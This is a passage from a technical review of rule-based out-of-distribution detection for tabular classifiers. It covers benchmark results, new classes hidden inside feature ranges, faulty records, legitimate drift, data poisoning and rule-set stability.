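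A third option is to use fewer features. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* bases its outlier score on which features matter for a fitted model's predictions. Changes in irrelevant features then cause fewer alarms, but a new class may differ in exactly those features. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, quantify this weakness for a distance that uses only the combinations of features that separate the known classes. Under their assumptions, this distance has an AUROC of 50% against a new class that differs only in the features it ignores. FERL's second signal instead uses the features that its rules did not test.

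### New classes inside the ranges

Patient G, who has a different disease, breaks no rule because the clinic records only age and dose. If patients with that disease had the same distribution of ages and doses as the clinic's patients, any detector that used only those two features would have an AUROC of 50%.

Some differences between patient groups are hard to detect. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report results for 24 detectors on intensive-care data. For a split by age, the best AUROC was 51.7% on eICU and 57.0% on MIMIC-IV. For a split by ethnicity, the best on eICU was 61.1%. The type of unit that first admitted the patient was easier to detect, with a best AUROC of 79.7% on MIMIC-IV.

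The rule "age over 70" would have separated the two age groups perfectly. Either the detectors' input didn't include the patients' ages, or the other columns obscured them. The latter is possible because the researchers turned each measurement taken over time into 42 columns. In both cases, the simplest remedy is to record age and set a limit on it, which works only if someone knows in advance that age matters.

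Another test in the benchmark, which multiplied one feature of a normal patient by 10, 100 or 1,000, should favour simple rules. On eICU, a detector that compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours reached an AUROC of 84.4% for a factor of 10 and 90.5% for 1,000. The AUROC for a standard neural network's confidence fell from 40.5% to 14.2% as the factor grew. A box flags any multiplied value that leaves the training range, however large, but would miss a value of 0, which multiplication doesn't change. The benchmark did not include a box, so nobody has measured how one compares with these detectors.

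More recent evidence comes from tabular foundation models, which take a labelled table as input and classify new rows without further training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) reports that one such model, TabPFN v2, detected new classes better than six tree-based and neural models on all four datasets tested. Wu and colleagues used a harder test, NEO-Tab, a benchmark of 14 tables whose rows belong to entities such as people, courses or periods of time. The detector must flag rows of a class that is missing from the training data and accept rows of known classes, and all the test rows come from new entities. For comparison, they also ran a random split, in which the known-class test rows came from entities in the training data.

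| Detector | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new entities | Lowest on any table, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCD | 86.5% | 81.8% | 48.8% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 78.6% | 74.2% | 48.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance on internal features | 85.6% | 73.6% | 50.6% |
| Isolation forest | 71.3% | 70.5% | 41.4% |
| ECOD | 62.5% | 63.1% | 40.2% |
| TabPFN v2's confidence | 67.6% | 56.6% | 13.1% |

None of the 17 detectors in the full comparison was a rule set. ECOD is the closest to a range check, because it measures how far each value lies in the tails of its feature and adds up the results. It had the worst average rank of the 17. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many new classes have ordinary values on each feature and differ only in how those values are combined.

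Even the best detector's AUROC depends heavily on which class is treated as unknown. The main test held out the smallest suitable class in each table. When Wu and colleagues held out the second-smallest instead, CCD's average AUROC dropped from 81.8% to 68.9%.

Results in materials science are worse still. *MOOD* (2026) covers 264 test settings for models that predict the properties of materials. The median AUROC of every unsupervised detector was within one percentage point of 50%, and even small models trained with labels averaged only about 54%. Rule sets may do no better on such data, but we need direct tests to know. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable collection of 790 tabular datasets with real-world anomalies, 856 with statistical outliers and 800 synthetic ones. The previous standard benchmark had 57 datasets.

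Rules can't detect a change that doesn't affect any recorded feature. For example, the clinic's supplier might change the tablet's coating so that patients absorb twice as much of the same dose. Ages and doses stay the same, so the rules raise no more alarms than before, but the classifier underestimates the risk of side effects. The clinic can discover this only by comparing predictions with outcomes, which takes time, and some patients may be harmed first. Recording the type of tablet would reveal the change at once, but the clinic can't record everything, and each new feature adds false alarms.

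### Faulty records

A typing error can widen a range far more than the clinic's stray three-year-old did. In an invented example, 999 patients have doses that average 22 mg, with a standard deviation of 8 mg and a maximum of 40 mg. For the thousandth patient, someone types 2,200 mg instead of 22. The table shows how this error changes three kinds of upper limit.

| Upper limit | Without the error | With the error |
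|---|---|---|
| Largest dose | 40 mg | 2,200 mg |
| Mean plus four standard deviations | 54 mg | 301 mg |
| Fifth-largest dose | just under 40 mg | almost unchanged |

Fariha and colleagues chose the mean and standard deviation because one atypical record can greatly change a range. Their limit moves less, but the error also inflates the standard deviation, and the resulting limit of 301 mg is far too high. Using the fifth-largest dose as the limit is safer. This tolerates up to four such errors and adds about 1% in false alarms for each feature trimmed at both ends. A faulty device that produces dozens of wrong values would still distort the limit.

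A stretched limit is easier to notice in a readable rule. Any doctor who sees "dose at most 2,200 mg" will know that something is wrong, but the same error in a limit on a weighted sum of four features, or on a neuron's activation, would be much harder to spot.

The rules loosen gradually as the amount of unwanted training data grows. In one experiment, Fariha and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people from records of sitting, standing and lying, and treated walking and running as the change to detect. As they mixed more walking and running into the training data, the constraints flagged these activities less strongly, but the classifier also became better at handling them, so they consider the weaker alarms desirable. This reasoning holds when the added records are genuine and the classifier also learns from them, but not when the records are corrupted, because those widen the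 accepted region without improving the classifier.

### Populations that change legitimately

Suppose a feature is normally distributed, and a rule sets its upper limit so that 1% of in-distribution inputs exceed it. If the feature's mean later rises by half a standard deviation, 3.4% of inputs exceed the limit, and if it rises by one standard deviation, about 9% do. As with the clinic's older winter patients, the alarms are technically correct but probably unwanted if the classifier still works.

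New entities have the same effect even without any change over time. NEO-Tab's random-split comparison kept the OOD rows the same, so AUROC was lower on new entities only because the known-class rows looked more unusual. In a stricter version of this test, Wu and colleagues kept the training data fixed and found that 13 of 14 detectors rated rows from new entities as more unusual than rows from familiar ones, with AUROC falling by up to 20.3 points. On one table of gesture recordings, TabPFN v2's median confidence was 98% for known gestures by familiar entities, 51% for known gestures by new entities, and 76% for the unknown class. A confidence threshold would therefore have flagged known gestures by new entities before the unknown class.

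If alarms increase mainly on one or two conditions and in one direction, and experts find nothing wrong in a sample of the flagged cases, this suggests legitimate drift. A batch detector could also detect the change, although small batches also cause false alarms.

CCD's remedy is to measure in advance how unusual a new entity normally looks. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training rows into at most five parts, keeping all rows of an entity together. For data that change over time, use periods instead.
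2. Score the rows of each part against the other parts. Each row is then a known-class row from an entity that the detector has not seen.
3. Compare a new row's score with these scores, and not with scores for familiar entities.

CCD does this for three distances and the model's confidence. It gives less weight to distances that change sharply for new entities, and it adds the model's confidence only to the extent that this confidence stays high on the held-out rows.

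A clinic can test its rules by learning them without one of its wards, counting how many of that ward's patients they flag, and repeating this for each ward. If the rules flag too many patients, the clinic can widen their limits. But with ten features, moving both limits on each feature outwards by 5% of the range between them multiplies the volume of the box they define by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so the rules will probably miss more out-of-distribution inputs. The test also assumes that future wards resemble past ones. If a clinic has five wards and a sixth is exchangeable with them, the sixth still has a 1/6 chance of being the most unusual.

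The other remedy is to relearn the rules from recent data. This keeps alarms down while the population drifts, but if an unwanted change happens slowly enough, each update accepts a little more of it. To guard against this, the clinic can compare new rules with the original ones as well as the previous version, and have someone approve any limit that has moved a long way, though this takes staff time at every update.

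### Deliberate interference

An attacker who can add records to the training data may be able to widen the region the rules accept, and frequent relearning gives them more opportunities. Before release, a team should test how much the rules change when a small share of the data comes from an untrusted source. It can also log each record's source and keep a protected set of inputs that every new version must flag. These checks delay legitimate updates too.

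An attacker who knows the rules may choose inputs that satisfy them, and the exact distance to a box offers no protection against those inputs. Readable rules make this threat worse, because an explanation that helps an operator can also help an attacker. Keeping the rules secret is a weak defence because they can leak, and it prevents people from challenging decisions that affect them. It is safer to include features that the attacker can't easily control and to add a second detector that uses different information, although that detector will raise false alarms of its own. Authorised testers who know the rules should measure how many unwanted inputs still get through, because tests on ordinary OOD data don't reveal this.

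### Too many rules, or different ones each time

Adding rules can reduce empty space, but too many make the set unreadable. Liu (2025) suggests in *MOSS* that a person can audit a set of fewer than about 20 rules by hand. At 30 seconds per rule, checking the 15,850 rules that Fu and colleagues compiled for one dataset would take 132 hours. Keeping the set small also has drawbacks, as FERL's compact trees showed on new classes.

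A short rule set can still be hard to trust if a slightly different training sample gives different rules. The usual measure of stability is the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, which for two rule sets is

2 × (number of rules in both) / (total number of rules in the two sets)

Two sets of 15 rules that share six have a Dice coefficient of 12/30, or 0.4. The method's stability is the average coefficient between rule sets learned from many pairs of resampled datasets.

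Correlated features are one reason that few rules recur across resamples. Suppose that height and weight are equally useful in a rule, so that the rule learned from each resample uses one of them at random. The probability that five resamples all lead to the same choice is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. If each of nine rules involves such a choice, an average of only about 0.56 rules will appear in all five sets.

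Liu compared three methods on data about a galaxy. Each method used nine rules to predict a number and was tested on five splits of the data into training and test sets. R² is the share of variation in the test data that the rules explain.

| Method | Selects rules for | Rules found in all five sets | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | stability | 2 | 0.74 |
| RuleFit | accuracy | 0 | 0.85 |
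| MOSS | both | 4 | 0.83 |

SIRUS grows trees on many resampled versions of the data and keeps the rules that recur most often. MOSS starts from the same candidate rules and their frequencies, then looks for the small set with the lowest prediction error whose frequencies add up to at least a chosen total. It repeats the search for different totals to show the trade-off between accuracy and stability. Across about 30 datasets with 15 rules each, MOSS's recommended setting had a 2% lower R² than FIRE, one of the two most accurate competitors, but was 190% more stable.

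Rules can change between runs on the same data because many methods use random numbers. *SIRUS* (2019) reports running three methods twice each on the SECOM dataset. RuleFit and Node harvest gave long lists of rules that differed between runs, while SIRUS gave the same six rules both times. All three predicted about as well as a random forest. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020) calls stability the critical requirement for an interpretable model, since many rule learners match tree ensembles in accuracy but few are stable.

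These experiments all concern rules that predict an outcome, and none measures the stability of an OOD detector. OverRule may also be unstable, because GLRM, a prediction method that also uses column generation, was among the least stable in Liu's tests. Counting identical rules is a poor measure for a detector. "Dose at most 40" and "dose at most 41" count as different rules, although they flag nearly the same patients. Two rule sets can also give the same result for every training patient but different results for a 75-year-old on 1 mg, if only one has a lower limit on dose. A better test would learn a rule set from each of several resamples and compare their decisions on calibration inputs and on random points from the empty parts of the feature space.

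Selecting for stability may also discard a rule that describes a small but legitimate group, because such a rule recurs in fewer resamples. The detector would then flag everyone in that group. Even a rule that recurs in every resample can be misleading, and the learned rules about faces, makeup and gray hair might well be examples.
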